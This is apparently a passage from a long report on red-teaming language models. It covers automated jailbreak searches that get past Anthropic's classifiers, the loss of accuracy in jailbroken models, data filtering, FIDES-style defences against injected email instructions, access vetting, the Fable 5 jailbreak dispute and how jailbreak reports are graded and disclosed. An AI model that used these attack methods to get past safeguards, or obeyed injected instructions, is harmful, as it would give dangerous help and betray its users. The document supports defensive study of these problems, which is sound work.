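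FAR.AI's launch statement describes a race in which attackers may give up, "make enough noise" for security staff to catch them, or find a model that breaks first. A safe rated to resist a break-in for 30 minutes has little value if nobody is listening for the alarm. A language model's safety likewise depends on whether the developer detects an attacker's search for a jailbreak before it succeeds. Red-team reports that give only the time to a jailbreak don't show whether this would happen. They could also record how many flags the testers triggered and when the developer would have closed their accounts.

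### The next user pays less

Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can copy it instead of inventing their own. The 10 minutes on the older of AISI's two systems was the time it took to find and use a jailbreak that somebody else had published, while the seven hours on the newer one included inventing a jailbreak. If the expert had posted the new technique online, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes until the developer fixed it.

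This kind of information is easy to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of characters that researchers compute. Some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which FAR.AI estimates a person could find in about fifteen minutes. The difficulty of developing an attack for the first time therefore protects other people only if the first attacker keeps the technique secret or the developer patches it quickly. While the technique stays secret, anyone who knows it can still use it, and the developer can't patch it without discovering it.

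AI also reduces the work needed to discover an attack in the first place. A program can now do much of what Microsoft's testers did by hand, and an attacker can run it overnight. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, used Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated adaptive attack, on the classifiers that protected Anthropic's models. A single run produced 135 versions of the attack. With these, 23 to 25 of the 25 harmful biology queries tested (92 to 100 per cent) got past the classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it was protecting. The test was small, but a safeguard that misses at least 23 of 25 queries has largely failed against this attack.

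The same tools also help defenders. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip searching for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Few attackers could afford that much computing. A developer can also run the search before release, without having its accounts banned, and train the safeguards on whatever it finds. But AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in that model, so cheaper search will favour defenders only if their patches also cover attacks they have not found.

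### Attackers can choose the model

Someone who wants instructions for an attack can try several models. If two models could both help, and a jailbreak costs $58 on one and $14,000 on the other, the attacker will pay $58. Raising the higher price to $100,000 would make no difference to that attacker. FAR.AI therefore argues that the safety of the whole field depends on the weakest capable model within an attacker's reach.

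More recent measurements still show wide gaps between models. In Gray Swan's November contest, the easiest model to break was 38 times as easy to break as the hardest. On 1 December, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that also compares models from different companies. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. Models also gain points for answering harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

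The index tests open-weight models on the company's own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated user could run them that way. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections those include. The comparison therefore reflects the choice an attacker would face. But the first version covers only common techniques, with more sophisticated ones to follow, so it has the same limitation as FAR.AI's leaderboard. A high score would show that common techniques fail, but would provide little evidence about the resources a more sophisticated attack would require.

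To address the problem of the weakest model, FAR.AI proposes a minimal standard under which every developer's models should withstand the attacks that competitors' models already withstand. FAR.AI stresses that meeting it does not make a model secure. The standard could make the weakest commercial model more expensive to attack, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce it on copies that users run themselves. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from these models and switch off any separate classifier.

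AISI nevertheless sees a use for strong defences on the best models. A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive systems, and weaker or unprotected ones catch up as the cost of building them falls. If the first systems are well protected, society has some time to prepare before the ability becomes cheap and widely available, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". A vaccine developed during that time would still help after every safeguard had failed. On this argument, safeguards only have to hold while the most advanced models stay clearly ahead, which is much easier than holding forever. The argument fails if even one of the leading models is cheap to break, as two of the four FAR.AI tested were.

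### Do jailbroken models get worse?

Even a successful jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues found that two ways of disguising requests lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions by a third or more. Nikolić and colleagues, as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, had earlier tested eight attacks on older models and found losses from almost nothing to more than 90 per cent. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrote the request. If those losses had lasted, they would have seriously hindered attackers who rely on rephrasing.

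Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether the loss persists in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 encoded the text. For each jailbreak and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might.

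When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent when it could reason at length before answering. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every question set than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. This weakens the idea that attackers will settle for the model that is easiest to attack, because a stronger one may be worth the extra effort even if jailbreaking makes it less accurate.

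The improvement seems to come mainly from stronger models being better at decoding disguised text. Wei and colleagues found that weaker models could not read some encoded requests at all. At the next stage, models can read the request but answer it badly, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this stage is ending too.

The average also includes many jailbreaks that no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, but only the loss of accuracy from those that still work matters to an attacker. One complex encoding got between 52 and 92 per cent of harmful queries past the classifier, but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did at least as well against the classifier and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The versions that best avoided the classifier did not make the model's answers any worse. The researchers think this is because the attack leaves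 the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance somewhat. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12 per cent on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a longer task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 per cent. Building a weapon is more like a long task than a multiple-choice question, so the 7.7 per cent figure may understate the loss in the cases that matter most. However, according to Penligent, AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of hacking skill.

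The study covers one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. But its conclusion runs against Anthropic's interest, because the company had used the weakness of jailbroken answers as part of the evidence in its 2025 safeguards report. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability in a safety case unless they have measured the reduction for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

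## Can the danger be reduced without covering every phrasing?

Jailbreaking a model achieves little if the model lacks the dangerous ability or has no way to use it. Some defenders therefore limit what a model knows, what it may do or who may use it, so that the wording of a request matters less. The critics' four steps may still be true of the model's refusals, but an attacker would gain little by getting past them.

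### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers can keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing it from the training data. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all of the text, and the others received versions without biology documents that might be relevant to weapons. The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of specialised biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

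The filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and put the harmless ones back, which took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged. Someone can get past a keyword filter by renaming things, but the people who wrote these documents had no reason to hide their subject.

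The filtered models did no better than chance when they were given each possible answer separately. When they were given all the answers together, filtering still lowered their scores, though slightly less than Circuit Breakers did. The researchers observed no loss of ability in other subjects.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted better than the alternatives. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

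The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle to an attacker. Finding suitable text may be a bigger one. The collection the researchers used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to put together.

The filtered models could still use information that somebody gave them, and they did well on 1,000 questions that each came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers largely prevented them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model's help, though this is less reassuring if the person can't understand it.

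### Why hacking is harder to remove

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how the models performed on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 per cent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts therefore reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

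In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the models had three attempts at each task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts with the released model would solve more tasks than three with the unfiltered version. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, but a loss of 9.5 points is small enough that more attempts could make up much of it.

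Moonshot traced the ability to security material scattered through its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks, and finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs. Moonshot also built the new model on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data from the start.

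Size alone does not seem to explain the difference. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. With filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine.

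O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. General skills can't be filtered out this way because they don't come from a small set of documents. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may assemble a dangerous ability from harmless material, for example by combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation methods. A developer could remove more material, but a model that knew nothing about software flaws could not help fix them.

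### How do testers show that an ability is missing?

To test refusals, a red team looks for a wording that the model will answer. To test a filter, it has to find out whether the model has the knowledge at all. Testers can use methods that ordinary users lack, such as working with a copy that has no refusal training, retraining it on related text, or giving it documents. If the model still cannot answer after extensive retraining, rewording the request is unlikely to work. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers that treat this resistance to retraining as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

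Testers can use stronger attacks than the users of a commercial model, who can usually send only prompts, and this makes the red team's job easier. Testers don't have this advantage with an open-weight model, because attackers can do everything the testers can and may spend longer on it.

Part of the original problem returns in both cases, because the testers are again looking for something and failing to find it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. One attack, which altered the models' internal signals, worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately.

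A model can also score well on a test without having the knowledge being tested. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random among the four options. The researchers therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to remove, but 56 per cent of what it removed should have been kept. The few documents a filter misses could matter, because Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies as long as any harmful part of the model remains, and no test can distinguish a part that is gone from one that is extremely small.

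It is much easier to show that an ability is present than to show that it is absent. Moonshot's 81 per cent is enough to show that Kimi K3.1 Pro has the ability, without any search for a special phrasing.

### Rules that the model cannot override

When a model works as an agent with tools such as email or a payment system, the software around it can block an action regardless of the model's output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that blocks actions in this way to stop prompt injection.

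The software attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces counts as untrusted if any of them was untrusted, and only people who may read all of the pieces may read the result:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the owner and the head baker can read the cake recipe, and only the head baker and the accountant can read the price list. Then only the head baker can read a document made from both.

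Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. It can block a payment if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it, or block a message if any recipient lacks permission to read the contents. A customer's email might tell the bakery's assistant to send out the recipe. The email is untrusted because of where it came from, so the software does not have to recognise the trick, whether it is written in plain English, in Welsh or in code.

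By themselves, such rules would stop the assistant from doing much after it read its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name such as "email 1", which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the main model needs information from the email, it can query a second model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the reply to a fixed form such as yes or no. The email's author may be able to make that reply wrong, but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

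Costa and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what share of tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent without rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
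| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84 per cent of tasks and FIDES completed 50 per cent. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling the stored text. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, FIDES's average lead over the basic agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other losses are harder to avoid, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how a prompt injection works.

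The zeros mean that no attack broke the rules, though attacks could still have other effects. AgentDojo's automatic checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after inspection. Across all the systems, the reclassified results included actions that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer.

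FIDES's guarantee covers only data that the agent sends directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still be able to infer a little about the data that influenced those choices.

The more important limit for the critics' argument is that FIDES treats the user's requests as trusted. If a customer asks how to make a weapon, no rule applies, because the request is trusted and the answer is only text. A company could use labels to keep a stored recipe from customers, but the facts a model learned in training have no labels.

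### Proof in place of sampling

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses proof-checking software rather than a benchmark to prove or disprove that each of 25 small example agents is secure. Some of these agents use labels like those in CaMeL, another system that keeps untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions.

Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same rules but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also have learned from the twin. An agent whose job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can therefore do so and still be secure, but it is not secure if instructions in an email also cause it to include a password reset code.

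One theorem covers agents that permanently lose every tool an injected instruction could use as soon as they read anything untrusted. Such an agent is secure if each injected instruction causes only one action and the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. The proof lets the attacker choose which texts the model will treat as instructions, so it holds however the injection is phrased.

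Small details determine whether a rule works. In one of Dongol's examples, the user's approval of a reply permits the agent to send one message. An injected instruction can use that approval to send private data instead. This attack fails if the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, but an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data was identical to the reply.

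These proofs apply only to agents that make their plan before reading anything untrusted. They do not cover agents that choose each step as they go, or attacks that make an agent do something harmful without leaking data.

Where a proof applies, the red team has to look for differences between the proof and the product, such as a wrong label, a missing rule or a bug in the software that enforces the rules. *SPA* (2026) notes that when a system uses richer rules, its guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Checking these policies is much more like ordinary software testing than like searching through possible phrasings, because an agent has a limited number of tools and testers can replace the model with a program that attempts forbidden actions directly.

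They also need to check that the agent can still do its job because, as Dongol points out, a system that blocks every action is secure by this definition.

### Restricting the strongest version to vetted users

A classifier cannot distinguish a security engineer from a criminal who sends the same words, but a developer can check who its users are before giving them access, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos. In early June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations would have access to the model, which the company considered too dangerous for the general public. A week later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

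Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as available to vetted organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a programme that extends this approach to the company's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, reducing their safeguards for security workers it has checked.

A red team could test the vetting by applying under a false identity, trying to steal an approved user's login, or looking for ways an approved organisation's staff could misuse the model. An applicant can also tell a false story in countless ways, but the developer can check it outside the conversation, for example by looking at company records or calling the employer. That should make vetting easier to test than a safeguard that relies only on the user's words.

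Limiting access to approved users still doesn't guarantee safety. If each of 200 approved organisations had a 1 in 500 chance of losing control of its access in a given year, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one did. The developer would therefore also have to monitor approved users.

Vetting lets the developer make Fable 5's classifiers stricter, because at least some of the professionals they would obstruct can apply for the version for approved users. The developer still has to test phrasings on the public version, because someone who gets past its classifiers can do much of what an approved user can.

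O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine vetting with filtering. A developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and put it in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. Someone who jailbroke the public version would find much less to extract, and ordinary access controls would protect the database. This would work better for facts than for skills such as hacking.

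Restricting access to a model also loses its value once a similar model is available to everyone. In November 2026, about five months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's model, despite being trained on filtered data, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

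According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying its model still lagged behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But the developers of those closed models can still add safeguards or close accounts, which Moonshot cannot do for downloaded copies. Three simulated networks are a small sample of hacking work, but they suggest that vetting gave defenders months rather than years to prepare.

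### When the words themselves do the harm

None of these approaches helps much against a threatening letter or a racist joke. Neither contains a rare fact that a filter could remove, and a model needs no tools to write either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspected that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

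A developer cannot reserve this ability for vetted customers either, because a model that can write a comforting letter can also write a cruel one. Refusal training and classifiers remain the main protection against such harms, and red teams still have to test them on a sample of possible requests.

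## What happens when a tested model is jailbroken anyway?

After a model is released, someone may find a jailbreak that the red team missed or thought unimportant. This happened to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within three days of its release, and Anthropic and the US government reacted very differently.

### Withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations. The company's main evidence from red teaming was its bug bounty, in which outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one either, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Quartz (2026) put testing by the US government, AISI and other organisations at thousands of hours in total. Both figures concern only universal jailbreaks, so they don't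 show how many narrower ones the testers found.

According to Security Point Break's *Anthropic Puts Mythos on a Leash* (2026), Anthropic said at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible. In Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam cautioned that any claim of jailbreak resistance describes only one moment in time.

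A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have "liberated" the model, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the text had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest was general information from public sources. According to Anthropic, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers.

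The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Most researchers would use the term if someone talked a model out of its own refusals. Anthropic used it only for attacks that also defeat the main safeguards and give real help with something dangerous. Outsiders could not settle the factual question of whether Pliny had got such help, because they had a few screenshots and Anthropic had the usage records.

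Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

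Anthropic then tested whether less capable models could do the same. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 were also able to find the flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic also trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

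The comparison with weaker models is the best reason to think that Amazon's technique was not very dangerous, but it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. On other programs, the technique might have let Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models would miss. A flaw may also be easier to recognise once somebody has located it, and Anthropic's account leaves out how much help the weaker models had.

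The comparison also makes it unclear how useful the new classifier is. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If those flaws are typical of what the technique can uncover, the classifier prevents very little and causes more false alarms for programmers. If the technique could have uncovered flaws that are harder to find, the classifier is more useful, but the comparison is less reassuring.

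At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI also found none in July using static attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

### Does one jailbreak refute a safety claim?

The answer depends on what the developer claimed. The table sets out four claims that somebody might make about Fable 5.

| Claim | Did Anthropic make it? | Does Amazon's report refute it? | Would a universal jailbreak refute it? |
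|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | Yes | No | No, if someone found it later |
| No universal jailbreak exists | No | No | Yes |
| The safeguards block everything they should | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 gives attackers no unique offensive abilities | Yes | Not if weaker models can do the same | Yes, if it unlocked such abilities |

The first claim describes a past test, so no later discovery can make it false, but anyone who read it as a promise about the future was likely to be disappointed. The last claim matters most to the public, and a single example could refute it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's report contained no such example.

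When Anthropic restored the model, it wrote that "it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks. It expects many minor jailbreaks and some that are harmful but narrow, and hopes that it or its partners will find the major ones before criminals do. Hall agrees that each new model has been harder to break but writes that "the door never quite latches". Hall's company already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5.

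If a developer predicts that its model will be jailbroken, a jailbreak doesn't prove the developer wrong, and it's hard to tell what would. Suppose the bakery says its assistant will never reveal anything important about the plum cake. A customer tricks the assistant into giving the oven temperature, and the bakery replies that most cakes bake at that temperature. Another gets the number of eggs, and the bakery replies that this number is also common. Both replies may be true, but unless the bakery wrote down beforehand which parts of the recipe were important, it can call any leak unimportant.

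A jailbreak can also be evidence against a claim without refuting it. If experts can find minor jailbreaks in nearly every model within three days, finding one is only weak evidence that a model is badly protected. A universal jailbreak that a beginner could find in an afternoon would be much stronger evidence, because few well-protected models would have one.

In June 2026 the developers and the government had no agreed way to make such distinctions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" on the day of the controls, while the government considered it serious enough to restrict the model. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns. OpenAI said this should not become the normal way to release a model.

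### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
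| Breadth | The technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works for a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but take great skill to prompt, or it might be easy to use but help only novices. Output that mixes good answers with many bad ones scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0 and the grading stops.

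Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that allowed attackers to take over servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found it then, when no other tool or model could, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak as more severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, Anthropic would rate the jailbreak CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

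Rating a jailbreak by what it adds beyond existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix it, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that only repeats what a free scanner can do. But it makes the scale a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving. The ratings of a model's jailbreaks could fall from CJS-3 to CJS-0 over a year without any change to the model, because other tools had gained the same abilities.

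The baseline also depends on other developers. If one company releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards, attackers can use it instead, so similar jailbreaks of better-protected models would be rated less severe. Each rating would be a fair estimate of what that jailbreak adds, but the ratings would fall even though the overall danger had grown.

Adding up the scores can understate how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that finds one flaw scores zero for breadth, even if half the world's companies use the flawed software. Anthropic therefore allows graders to raise the calculated level, but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when the output includes a new and critical flaw in common software, or when the developer has no quick way to stop the technique. Discoverability can also change quickly, because a secret technique becomes easy to find once somebody posts it.

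Software companies already use a severity scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and the Forum's members include several of the companies that worked on the earlier draft.

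A software flaw usually has a location in the code, which makes two reports of it easy to match, but a jailbreak has no such location. If a developer blocks a technique and a reworded version works the next day, graders have to decide whether it is a new jailbreak or the old one, which the developer failed to fix. Anthropic's breadth criterion counts the tasks that a technique works for, not the ways to word it. A technique with a thousand effective wordings could therefore get the same breadth score as one with a single wording, even though it would be much harder to block.

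### Developers as their own examiners

Even a good scale doesn't settle who should do the grading. Anthropic judged Pliny's screenshots, compared Amazon's results with results from other models, and concluded that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor. It has the records and expertise to make these judgments, but also a commercial interest in the outcome.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers usually grade jailbreak reports by unpublished rules, so one company may treat a failure as critical while another considers it minor. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate what testers find. Barton-Cooper manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. Both might benefit from a larger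 role for outside testers, but they also have direct experience of reporting jailbreaks.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Google directs people who find jailbreaks to the reporting tools in its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which have no place to describe a method. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because such problems take long-term work by people from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for new attacks of a known kind, but don't show that the approach works for every jailbreak.

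OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people they accept, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who finds that one technique works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a published jailbreak can help criminals until the developer blocks it. Security researchers have traditionally handled this risk with an embargo of a few months before publication.

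Permanent secrecy also makes clean results harder to interpret. If the bakery pays people to trick its assistant on condition that they never discuss what they find, customers will hear of no successful tricks whether the contestants found zero or fifty. The public can rely on a company's report of no universal jailbreaks only as far as it trusts the company.

Fear of lawsuits may add to the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help prove that its developer was negligent. That worry is a possible motive for leaving a report unanswered, but it doesn't prove why any particular company did so.

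After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks, with much looser rules. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same rules for other dangers, and suspect that cybersecurity came first because of government pressure.

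They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a public standard, alert every affected developer, and publish how often each model fails and how long repairs take. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

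Developers already exchange some findings privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the subjects its members can share. This may help one company block an attack that another has seen, but outsiders still can't check the record.

### What do the rules require?

A rule about red teaming can require a developer to search for failures, to stay within a threshold, or to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A search can find problems to fix without showing that the model is safe. A threshold gives a clear result only if testers can measure the quantity it limits. An argument can combine many kinds of evidence, but someone has to judge whether it is sound.

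The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce serious risks, but it sets no maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories test their models, define risk levels in advance and explain in a report why the risk from a new model is acceptable. Each company proposes its own levels, however, so two signatories could accept different risks.

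METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for the documents that such rules require. The template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code. It provides for independent assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents and a review at least once a year. But METR states that it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could have all the required documents and still have an unsafe model.

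Developers' own safety frameworks rely mostly on thresholds, but these usually concern what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests whether a model has them and adds safeguards if it does. Red teams are well suited to testing for abilities, because one convincing demonstration proves that an ability is present. How well the safeguards must work is a separate question, and rephrasing makes that one difficult to answer.

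The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides whether to release a model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the same index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates uneven testing and little outside input.

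Outside auditors could supply some of that independence. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits. Such a commitment does not require a search, a threshold or a reasoned case, so its value depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. An auditor would learn little about untested phrasings by checking only that a company ran its promised tests, but could learn much more if allowed to repeat the attacks, hire different attackers and read the secret bounty reports.

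Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A common standard would make results easier to compare. But if the same companies write the standard and pay for the grading, it will only partly address the complaint that developers grade their own models.

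### Red-team results in a safety case

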